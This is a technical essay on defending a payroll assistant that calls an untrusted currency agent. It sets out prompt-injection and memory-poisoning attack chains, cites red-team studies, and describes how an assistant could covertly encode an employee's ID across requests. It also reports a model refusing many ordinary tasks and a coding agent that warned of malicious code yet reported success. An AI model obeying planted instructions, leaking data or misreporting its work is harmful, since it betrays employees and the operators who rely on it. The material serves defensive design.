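A minimal request keeps the employee's data away from the currency agent, but the payroll assistant still has to use the answer. With ADK's ordinary `AgentTool`, that answer can be any text, and the assistant's model reads it in the same prompt as the salary, the ID number and the medical conversation. A hostile currency agent can therefore cause harm without seeing this data, by returning an instruction to the assistant's model.

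A language model receives its prompt, including any labels, as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority over text from a tool, but training only makes this likely. Willison writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one category of text and treat another only as data.

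The assistant also can't ignore everything a callee suggests. If the currency agent reports that it needs the code "USD" instead of "US dollars", the assistant should correct the request and try again. A malicious instruction can look just like this error report.

### From a reply to an unwanted action

Suppose the payroll assistant can send email, and the company uses `AgentTool` without a strict wrapper.

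1. The currency agent returns the correct sum in euros, followed by a sentence that presents some further action as part of the conversion.
2. ADK adds the whole reply to the assistant's session as the result of the function call.
3. The assistant's model receives the reply along with the employee's data and the list of available tools.
4. If the model takes the extra sentence as part of its task, it outputs a call to the email tool, with the payroll record as the message and an outside address as the recipient.
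5. The program sends the email, because the assistant has permission to send email.
6. The model tells the employee what her 2,400 dollars come to in euros.

The currency agent used none of the employee's data. The supplier only had to guess that a payroll assistant could send email. Security researchers call a program like this assistant a "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into misusing its rights by someone who has fewer.

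Putting the payroll assistant in a process sandbox would not necessarily help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make an agent send private data in a plausible message.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three frameworks in which a coordinating agent or a fixed schedule assigns work to other agents. All the agents were honest, but one read a hostile web page or file containing a false error report, which it passed on as its own finding. The system then acted on the report, and the attack counted as successful if the system ran the attacker's code as a result.

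Triedman and colleagues report that the attack, when it used a web page that led to a malicious download, succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Plain averages of the individual model results in their table are higher, from 48.5% to 76.5%. Older prompt injections, which did not imitate error reports, almost never worked on the same systems.

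GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the researchers asked it to directly, but systems built on it ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web trials. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but then reported success to the coordinator, which had another agent run the code. A hostile currency agent could cause this more easily because it can write the false report itself. The damage would depend on the assistant's tools, and a payroll assistant that cannot run code is safe from this particular outcome.

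*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested messages between agents more directly, using a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and 50 versions of each attack. Instructions in one agent's output made the receiving agent exceed its role in 36% of attempts. The paper tested every attack on three models from 2024 and reported only the highest rate, so a typical rate would be lower.

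In one set of tests, cryptographic signatures on messages cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures would do little to protect the payroll company, because a hostile supplier can sign its own replies. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol for communication between agents, assumes this kind of attacker, who is fully authenticated and follows the protocol's rules.

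#### Newer models

Recent models resist hostile instructions much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The researchers divided the tools among specialist agents under one coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, and this tendency to refuse may have lowered its attack success rate.

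These were fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the target can succeed more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes earlier research in which attackers who kept revising their text raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90%. It also reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude follow fewer than 1% of attacks that people devised against other models in a public competition.

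*A2M* (2026), which tested hostile third-party tools, also found that attacks worked better on the model they were tuned against. Attacks developed against GLM-4.6 succeeded 74.4% of the time on that model and 24.5% of the time on four others. GPT-5 often called the hostile tool, but the attack never achieved two of its three goals in the tests and achieved the third in 22% of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to trigger a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants put the hostile text in outside content such as emails and documents, and a callee's reply reaches the model in much the same way.

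Even 0.5% is high for a service that a company calls constantly. At 10,000 conversions a month, about 50 attacks would succeed if every reply contained one. A better model helps, but the company also needs a defence that works when the model is fooled.

### A typed reply

The simplest defence is to keep the callee's text away from the assistant's model. The strict wrapper described earlier already discards the callee's state changes and accepts only an amount and a currency code. Its check could work like this:

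```
def check_reply(raw, request):
    if length(raw) > 100:
        return CONVERSION_FAILED
    reply = parse_exactly(raw, fields=["amount", "currency"])
    if reply is invalid:
        return CONVERSION_FAILED
    if reply.currency != request.target:
        return CONVERSION_FAILED
    if not 0.01 <= reply.amount <= 1_000_000:
        return CONVERSION_FAILED
    return Money(round(reply.amount, 2), request.target)
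```

The last line builds a new value from a rounded number and the company's own copy of the currency code. The assistant's model never receives the callee's original characters, so odd spacing or a hidden character cannot reach it.

This leaves the callee with about 100 million possible amounts, or 26.6 bits. The callee can still report a false amount, but 26.6 bits leave little room for an instruction, and nothing about an amount would lead the model to treat it as one.

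The protection depends on the types being narrow. If a developer adds an optional `note` field that accepts any string, a reply can have the correct structure and still contain a paragraph of instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can hold, from lowest to highest: a yes-or-no value, a choice from a fixed list, and free text. The payroll company could safely replace the note with a fixed list of error codes.

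A classifier that looks for instructions in free text is weaker, since rewording the instructions can defeat it. Paul and Nandy combined one with structural checks and length limits. The combination reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

### The two-model pattern

Some replies have to be prose, such as an outside agent's draft of the employee's leave appeal. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way to handle such text without showing it to the model that controls the tools.

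1. The employee asks for a draft. A "privileged" model, which can use the assistant's tools, outputs a call to the letter agent and names the result `$LETTER`.
2. A controller, which is ordinary software, makes the call and stores the reply. It tells the privileged model only that `$LETTER` is ready.
3. The privileged model requests a shorter version. The controller sends the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools, and stores the output as `$SHORT`.
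4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$SHORT` to the employee, and the controller displays it.

An instruction in the letter might corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model cannot send an email, and the privileged model never reads the letter. A clean-room callee already resembles the quarantined model, since it has none of the caller's tools. The two-model pattern adds the rule that the model with tools must not read the callee's output.

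Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. Its answer is then a simple typed reply, which ordinary code can check and pass to the privileged model.

The employee still reads the text, which could persuade her to paste private information into a website. If the controller has inserted data into the letter, a link or image there could also carry that data out in its address, so the controller should remove links and images or allow only approved sites. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model also defeats it.

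Google DeepMind researchers also identified a flaw in this pattern in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to extract the address, but if an attacker has planted an instruction in them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the notes.

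### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. It keeps the two models but also records where each piece of data came from. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python before reading any outside data. Suppose the employee asks the payroll assistant to pay her 2,400-dollar expense claim in euros. The program might be:

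```
rate   = currency_agent(source="USD", target="EUR")
amount = 2400 * rate
send_payment(recipient=employee_account, amount=amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and marks every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Here, `rate` is marked as coming from an untrusted callee, and `amount` inherits that mark because the program calculated it from `rate`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the marks against a policy the company wrote.

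A hostile reply can only change the value of `rate`. It cannot add a line that emails the payroll record, because the program is already written when the reply arrives. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if its recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. Under that policy, the interpreter would stop `send_payment`, and the company could then ask a person to approve the payment or check the rate elsewhere.

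Reported results show strong security and a considerable loss of usefulness. In a rerun on AgentDojo reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let four attacks through. The rerun required adapting CaMeL's published code to the paper's version of the benchmark, so CaMeL may do better in a setup designed for it.

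Policies are an important part of CaMeL's protection. In reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but with them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Willison worries about who will write and maintain these policies, and that users will get so many requests that they approve them all.

Untrusted data can also influence which part of the program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". If the program sends payments above 5,000 euros to a manager, the currency agent can bypass the manager by returning a lower rate. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a more extreme case, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tool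 to run.

#### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each of three agents, a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's privileged model never read it, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

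The same thing could happen if the payroll assistant put the currency agent's text in a request to an email agent. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by splitting each request into a message, which contains trusted instructions, and a set of variables, which hold anything that came from a tool or another agent. The interpreter rejects a message that depends on tool output, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the names of the variables.

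Across five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks, individual CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. The two strongest models lost 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues configured no policies, so these figures leave out any tasks that a company's own rules would block.

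### FIDES

A program written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on the reply. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next action after each result, but it labels the data and checks every tool call against fixed rules.

Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. In the payroll case, the salary might be trusted and readable by the employee and HR. The currency agent's reply is untrusted, and the employee, HR and the supplier may read it. Text that combines the two is untrusted because one of its sources is, and only the employee and HR may read it because only they may read both sources.

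Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The assistant may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision and its inputs are trusted. It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule would stop the assistant from emailing the salary to the supplier even if a planted instruction had fooled the model.

If the assistant's model read the untrusted reply directly, everything it did next would be untrusted too, and the first rule would block most of its work. FIDES therefore stores the reply in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can send a question about the contents to an isolated second model and require an answer of a fixed type. For the appeal letter, the question could be whether the letter agent needs another document, with yes and no as the only accepted answers. A company can allow the assistant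 to act on that answer because the letter agent controls only one bit of information.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through with its rules turned off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The rules alone also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the main benefit of the variables is that the agent can still complete more tasks. The table shows how many tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

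| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. Others came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

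The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered all of those attacks. A payroll company has no list of the attacks it will face and would have to treat everything from outside as untrusted. The tests also left out the fixed answer types, so they do not measure how well that feature works.

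### A well-formed reply can still be false

None of these defences guarantees that the callee's answer is correct. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction could make their isolated model return an empty summary, which the assistant would then send to the right person. In the payroll case, suppose the correct answer is 2,208 euros and the currency agent returns 2,028. The amount is a positive number in the right currency and within the permitted range, so the typed reply passes.

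How much checking the amount needs depends on how it will be used. If the employee is only curious, the assistant can present the figure as an estimate and name the supplier. If the amount will go into a payslip or a payment, the company's own code should compare it with a rate from another source, such as a central bank. With a tolerance of 1%, the code would reject 2,028, which is about 8% too low.

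A hostile supplier can still cheat within the tolerance. An answer of 2,190 euros is only 0.8% low and would pass, leaving the employee 18 euros short. Over 10,000 such payments, the shortfall would be 180,000 euros. The company should therefore also check whether the errors tend to fall on one side, since honest timing differences should roughly cancel out.

Three sources give better protection than two because, if at most one rate is false, the middle rate always falls within the range of the two accurate ones. However, the sources have to be independent. Two agents that read the same web page will repeat the same mistake, and so may two suppliers that buy their rates from the same company.

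For a currency conversion, this check nearly makes the callee unnecessary, because a company that has a reliable rate can do the multiplication itself. An untrusted agent is more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. For example, finding which entries in a long ledger add up to a disputed total can take an extensive search, but the payroll company's code can confirm a proposed answer by looking up the entries and adding them.

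A program can verify the dates and the employee's name in the appeal letter, but a person who knows the case has to judge whether the argument is sound and the medical details are right. Before sending the letter, the assistant should tell the employee that the outside agent wrote it and have them read it.

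## What survives after the call ends

When a clean-room call ends, the wrapper deletes the callee's session and memory, but this alone does not satisfy the fourth premise, that nothing survives the call. The payroll assistant's own session still contains the reply, and if the currency agent runs on the supplier's server, the supplier may still have the request. The application can also copy the reply into memory that later sessions search, so an instruction planted in the reply can take effect months later.

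### How one reply affects later sessions

Memory poisoning means getting harmful text into an agent's long-term memory to change what the agent does later. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the process into writing, retrieval and utilisation. Suppose the payroll company uses an ordinary `AgentTool` that accepts free text.

1. **Writing.** The currency agent returns the correct amount, followed by a sentence claiming that the employee wants copies of her payslips sent to an outside address. The application adds the finished session to memory.
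2. **Retrieval.** Three months later, the employee asks for her latest payslip. A memory search returns the sentence because it mentions payslips.
3. **Utilisation.** The assistant's model treats the sentence as the employee's preference and sends a copy to the outside address.

The attack fails if any of these steps fails. The stored text doesn't have to match the original, and often won't, because memory software often summarises what it receives. A summary can even help the attacker by removing the source of a claim. For example, "The currency agent reports that the employee wants copies sent" may become "The employee wants copies sent".

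In ADK, what survives depends on the memory service. According to Google, two of the three Python services store the full conversation, so the supplier's exact words would remain. The third, Memory Bank, uses a language model to extract what seems meaningful and merge it with existing memories. A false preference could be merged into the same entry as a true one, which would make it harder to remove.

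### Memory-poisoning experiments

Early attacks required considerable access. Many memory systems convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and return the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) searched for a short trigger phrase that would move the embedding of any query containing it close to the attacker's records and away from all others. The attacker needed permission to write to part of the memory store and full access to the embedding model, and the victim's later query had to contain the phrase.

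Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and medical records, with poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. The agents retrieved these entries in 82% of attempts, and the attack succeeded end to end in 63%. Their abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the end-to-end rate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem in another experiment, where the reported rate covers only cases in which the writing step had already worked.

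#### An attack by an ordinary user

A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the store. The attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share a memory. In the medical version, the attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent looks up patient B and stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the process with shorter versions of the claim. Because the agent uses its earlier records as examples, it eventually looks up patient B even when the question doesn't contain the claim. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and may return patient B's prescription.

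The attacker's records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts, and later questions produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time. Attack success ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o. More harmless records in memory sometimes reduced attack success. On the first medical dataset, it fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second medical dataset and the shopping site.

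Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to detect the attack. With a prompt written for the medical agent, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one medical dataset but none of the 135 on the shopping site. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping queries but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical ones.

#### One poisoned tool result

In the payroll case, the attacker controls a tool's output. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *MemoryDojo*, using GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, let the agent finish its task, and then gave it further ordinary tasks in new sessions. After each session, the program passed the whole exchange, including tool results, to the memory system.

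The table covers 93 sequences of tasks, each within one area such as banking or travel. The last column shows the results after another model revised the instruction to suit the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it for a later task | Harmful action in at least one later session | Same, with revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% of runs | 89.8% of tasks | 45.7% of runs | 71.0% of runs |
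| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but often did not retrieve it. In one banking run, its session record contained the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts that omitted it.

An attack can also seem to fail and then work later. With the revised instruction on Graphiti, the agent took the harmful action in the original session in 4.3% of runs and in a later session in 30.1%. Each run had several later sessions, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Even so, a security test that stops when the call ends would miss most of these cases.

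Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues then filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. The agent took the harmful action in no more than 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, 45.2% of runs still included at least one harmful action, partly because these runs contained more tasks.

Deleting the original poisoned memory may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can save a record of what it did, which then supports the same action next time. All five systems retrieved such later records. In the payroll case, the assistant might save "Sent the payslip to the usual outside address", and this would remain after someone deleted the supplier's sentence.

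*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six kinds of memory poisoning on two agents and reported an average attack success rate of 50.5%. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection covered these attacks only partly.

A strict clean-room call keeps the untrusted agent's instructions out of the caller's memory, because its typed reply can't contain them. If a task needs a free-text reply, the two-model pattern protects the model that has tools, but only during the call. The company also has to keep the text out of memory, or that model may read it in a later session.

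### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause errors even when every user is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital database agent. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent saves this interpretation and applies it to a question from a colleague who means the calendar year. The colleague gets a wrong count and no sign of what happened.

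The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and tested GPT-4o on related tasks from other users. A convention in shared memory or shared conversation history changed the result in 57% to 71% of later runs, depending on the dataset. These rates don't measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, matched them with tasks they were likely to affect, and kept only tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

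A language-model filter, meant to remove personal conventions before the agent saved anything, cut contamination from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent shared only conversation. In the two medical databases, contamination fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The medical agent saved program code along with its conversations, and the filter could delete a sentence about rounding but leave the rounding command in the code. Without the filter, 98% of the failures on one of these databases were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than missing ones.

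Labelling each preference with its owner doesn't always stop an agent from applying it to someone else. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) gave agents labelled preferences from several users and told them that the current user's took priority. Some agents still applied other people's preferences, in one case another customer's preference for business-class flights.

A currency agent with a permanent memory might wrongly reuse one employee's request for the next. For example, if one employee asks for the month-end exchange rate, the agent might apply that rate to the next employee's expense claim. Starting each call with an empty memory prevents this. It also stops a web page that misleads the agent on Monday from affecting Tuesday's call through the agent's memory.

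### What remains on the caller's side

Deleting the callee's session and memory does not affect copies that the payroll company's own software has made.

| What remains | Where it may be | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The payroll assistant's session, and memory if the application saves the session there | Accept only typed values and exclude callee replies from automatic saving |
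| State changes | The caller's session, or every session under a `user:` or `app:` name | Discard them |
| Returned files | The artifact service, or a shared folder | Check them and limit which agents can open them |
| Logs | A logging plugin or monitoring service | Record typed values only and set a deletion date |

ADK makes it easy to save too much because its `add_session_to_memory` function takes the complete session, including the results of tool calls. A safer choice is `add_memory`, which saves only the entries the developer's code supplies, but not every memory service supports it. The payroll company's code could use `add_memory` to save "Converted 2,400 US dollars to 2,208 euros on 3 March", or it could save nothing, since the employee can ask again.

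Files need particular care if an agent treats them as instructions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks stored in conversation history, in memory and in "skills", which are saved procedures that an agent can reuse. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Agents that resisted an attack within one interaction could still fall for it when the attacker planted the text first and a later, unrelated request triggered it. The payroll company should therefore never let a callee save files in a folder from which the company's agents load skills.

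A returned file can also carry an instruction to other people's assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies a case where an assistant reads a poisoned document, stores the instruction in its memory, and later copies it into a document of its own. When another person's assistant reads that document, the process can repeat, although the two assistants never communicate directly. The outside agent's draft of the leave appeal could start this chain if the employee's assistant and then her manager's assistant read it.

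The payroll company still needs a record of what it asked and what the supplier answered, in case an employee disputes a converted amount on her payslip. It can keep the typed request and reply in an ordinary audit log that no agent can search.

### A remote agent keeps its own session

The payroll company can delete only what it controls. If the currency agent runs on the supplier's server, the two agents may communicate through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a common standard for calls between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A task contains a task identifier, a context identifier, its current state, its history and its artifacts. The supplier can therefore hold a full record of a single currency conversion.

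The context identifier, `contextId`, links separate tasks and messages. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, the remote agent returns one when a caller first contacts it, and may use it to manage what its language model receives. A caller that sends the same identifier again continues the earlier interaction. Two calls might go like this:

1. The payroll wrapper creates a temporary session and sends the amount and the two currencies.
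2. The supplier's agent answers and returns a `contextId`. It stores the exchange under that identifier.
3. The wrapper deletes its temporary session, but the connection software keeps the identifier.
4. For the next request, the wrapper creates another temporary session, and the connection software sends the old identifier with the request.
5. The supplier's agent opens its stored context and adds the new request to the earlier one.

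Both of the caller's sessions were new, and a test that examined only those sessions would pass. The supplier nevertheless has one continuous conversation.

Suppliers have practical reasons to keep such records. Microsoft (2026) describes a design in which each remote agent stores its own conversation history under the `contextId`, so the caller doesn't have to send a summary with every request, but every remote agent then needs its own storage. Pydantic's library for A2A servers has a storage component that keeps each task's message history and artifacts, along with the conversation context. Lukasz notes in *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents* that production systems typically keep ADK agents' sessions in persistent storage such as a remote database.

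The supplier may also receive more than the latest request. A reply in the GitHub discussion *How to pass the session information to remote a2a agent* explains that ADK does not share the caller's session with a remote sub-agent but does send the sub-agent earlier events as context. If the payroll company connected the currency agent this way, the supplier could receive the messages about medical leave, and deleting the payroll session would not remove the supplier's copy.

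#### Reused identifiers in kagent

kagent, an open-source framework for running agents on server clusters, shows how easily calls can share a remote session. It creates a new Runner and new tool objects for each request to the parent agent. The tool that contacts a remote agent generates a random context identifier when the program creates it, then uses that identifier for every message it sends. On the remote side, the identifier becomes the session ID.

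If the payroll assistant calls the currency agent twice while answering one message from the employee, both calls enter the same remote session. Her next message produces a new session identifier, but kagent also forwards her user ID, so the supplier could still connect the two sessions.

Under a proposed change to kagent, each outgoing request would carry the context identifiers of the parent agent and of the agent that started the chain, so that agents further down the chain can match related requests. This would help a company trace a fault through its own agents, but an outside supplier could use the same identifiers to link an employee's requests to one another.

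The identifier can contain personal information. The developer ftnext proposed a fix for ADK that builds A2A context identifiers from the application name, the user ID and the session ID. An identifier such as `ADK/payroll/employee-4821/session-93` would reveal to the supplier which employee each request concerned, even if the session part changed every time.

If the supplier's agent keeps one memory for all its customers, another customer could also use a MINJA-style attack to change the answers that the payroll company receives. A new session on the payroll company's side would not prevent this, but the typed reply would limit the damage to a false amount.

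### How small requests add up

The ceiling of 23.1 bits, too low for the 29.9 bits of an arbitrary ID number, applies to a single currency request. For *k* requests, each with *N* possible forms, the combined limit is:

```
I(S; R1,...,Rk) ≤ H(R1,...,Rk)
                ≤ H(R1) + ... + H(Rk)
                ≤ k × log2(N)
```

Two requests can therefore carry at most 46.2 bits, which is enough for the whole ID number. With the invented number 000-12-3456, a misused assistant could encode the first four digits, 0001, by adding one and asking to convert an amount of 2. It could encode the fifth digit by choosing one of ten agreed currency pairs. A second request, for an amount of 3,457, would carry the last four digits in the same way as the first four. The wrapper would accept both requests because each is valid on its own.

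A normal payroll assistant would have no reason to do this, and the ceiling describes the worst case. But honest requests can also reveal information when combined. Suppose the employee converts her pay to euros every month, and the amount sent to the supplier is 5,150 US dollars each time until it drops to 2,400. By comparing the requests, the supplier can tell that her pay has fallen, which no single request would reveal, and might guess that she is on leave.

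Both cases require the supplier to link requests. If the company sends 10,000 requests a month with no common identifier, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and the supplier has no obvious way to choose the right one. This protects the honest employee better than it protects against a misused assistant, which could hide a matching label in the requests. The request carrying five digits has 9 million possible forms but needs only 100,000 to encode the digits, so it could also carry one of 90 labels.

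If the company asks only for the exchange rate, each request can carry 9.8 bits. Three requests can carry 29.4 bits, slightly too few for an arbitrary ID number, and four can carry more than enough. The company could also limit how many calls the assistant makes for each employee, but a low limit would soon interfere with ordinary use.

These totals count only what is in the fields. If the supplier can tell in which second of a minute a request arrives, the request's timing can carry up to 5.9 more bits. An assistant can also convey 3 bits through the number of calls, by making anywhere from one to eight identical ones.

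For exchange rates, the payroll company can avoid the problem by requesting them on a fixed schedule. Its own program could fetch 29 rates against the US dollar every hour, whether or not any employee wants one, and use them to calculate the rate for every pair among the 30 currencies. The content, number and timing of the requests would then be the same whatever the employees were doing, so they would reveal nothing about the employees. This works only when the company can collect the answers in advance, which it can't do for a leave appeal.

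### Conditions for real disposal

For the fourth premise to hold as far as possible, deleting the temporary session has to come with four other measures.

1. **Identifiers that the supplier cannot link.** Each call needs a new context identifier and a new random user ID, with no headers that name the parent session. All employees should share one company account with the supplier, since individual accounts would identify them at every login.

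2. **No remaining write access.** The callee must not be able to change the caller's state, files or memory after the call. Under A2A, a task can keep sending status and file updates until it completes, fails, or one side cancels or rejects it. The wrapper should therefore cancel any unfinished task when it reaches the time limit, and ignore updates that arrive later. It should also revoke any credential it created for that call.

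3. **A stated retention rule.** The supplier should specify what it stores, for how long, and whether this includes logs, backups and agent memory. Even in a contract, such a rule is weaker protection than not sending the data.

4. **No automatic saving of replies.** The application should not add a callee's text to memory by default.

The company can test its own side by comparing state, memory and files before and after a call. The only new entries should be those it meant to keep. Testing the supplier is harder. If the supplier's agent accepts free text, the company can include an unusual made-up phrase in one request and ask about earlier requests in a later call. If the agent repeats the phrase, it has kept the phrase and connected the two calls. If it doesn't, the supplier may still have a copy that the agent did not use.

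## Routes outside the session: process, files, network and caches

The payroll company can meet the first four premises and still fail the fifth, which is that there is no other route to the caller's data. That premise fails completely if the supplier's package runs inside the payroll application.

A session is a data structure in the program's memory. Creating a second one gives ADK an empty place to record events, but it does not stop other code in the program from using the first. Any code that the payroll application loads has all the application's rights. It can read the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, often including passwords and API keys. It can open any file the application can open, perhaps including the database of stored sessions. Hostile code could also use Python's standard library to list many of the objects in the running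 program and search for the payroll session directly. It could replace the company's functions, including the one that checks replies.

The paired recordings would not show any of this, because they capture only what the framework passes to the callee. The company needs a process sandbox to close these routes.

### Untrusted prompts and untrusted code

How much sandboxing the payroll company needs depends on what the supplier delivers. If the supplier sends only a page of instructions, the company's own program can run them on a model with one tool, which looks up the exchange rate for two currency codes. Even if the instructions are hostile, the model can act only through that tool and cannot open files, so a process sandbox adds little.

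If the model has a shell, a tool that runs any command it receives, whoever controls the prompt can have the model write and run a program. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* gives an example that developers can easily overlook. A configuration can forbid an agent's file-writing tools but still allow the shell, which can write files wherever the sandbox or the machine permits. A prompt given to a model with a shell therefore needs the same containment as untrusted code.

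Trusted code can also need a sandbox if it processes complicated files from outside. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a video file that names another file on the machine as its subtitles. An agent that converts the video with a trusted tool could copy the machine's password file into the result.

If the supplier delivers a code package, the payroll company has only a description of what it does unless somebody inspects the code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, show a short tool that saves text to a file, as described, but also reports the text's length to a metrics service, which the description omits. A currency package could likewise report each conversion to an analytics company, without any malice on the supplier's part.

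Adam and colleagues propose automatically analysing a tool's code to find every point where it uses files or the network, then enforcing a policy at each of those points while the tool runs. They tried a prototype on one real tool server. The design protects against negligent or confused developers, but they must add a particular sandbox library to their code, so a company could not on its own apply the design to a finished package.

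Installing software needs as much care as using it, because loading a Python package runs some of its code before anyone calls a function. To use a web browser from a project they could not vouch for, Perot and Chen built it in a temporary sandbox, copied out the finished program, and ran it in another sandbox.

### Four kinds of boundary

The simplest boundary is a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the currency agent can no longer read the payroll program's objects. But a process running under the same user account can usually open the same files, and it inherits the parent's environment variables unless the code that starts it clears them. Running it under a separate account with few rights removes much of this access.

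A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes on the machine. But containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and a bug in how it handles one can give a program control of the whole machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* therefore describes unknown or untrusted code in containers as a potential risk to the host kernel, and offers gVisor and microVMs as an extra layer of protection.

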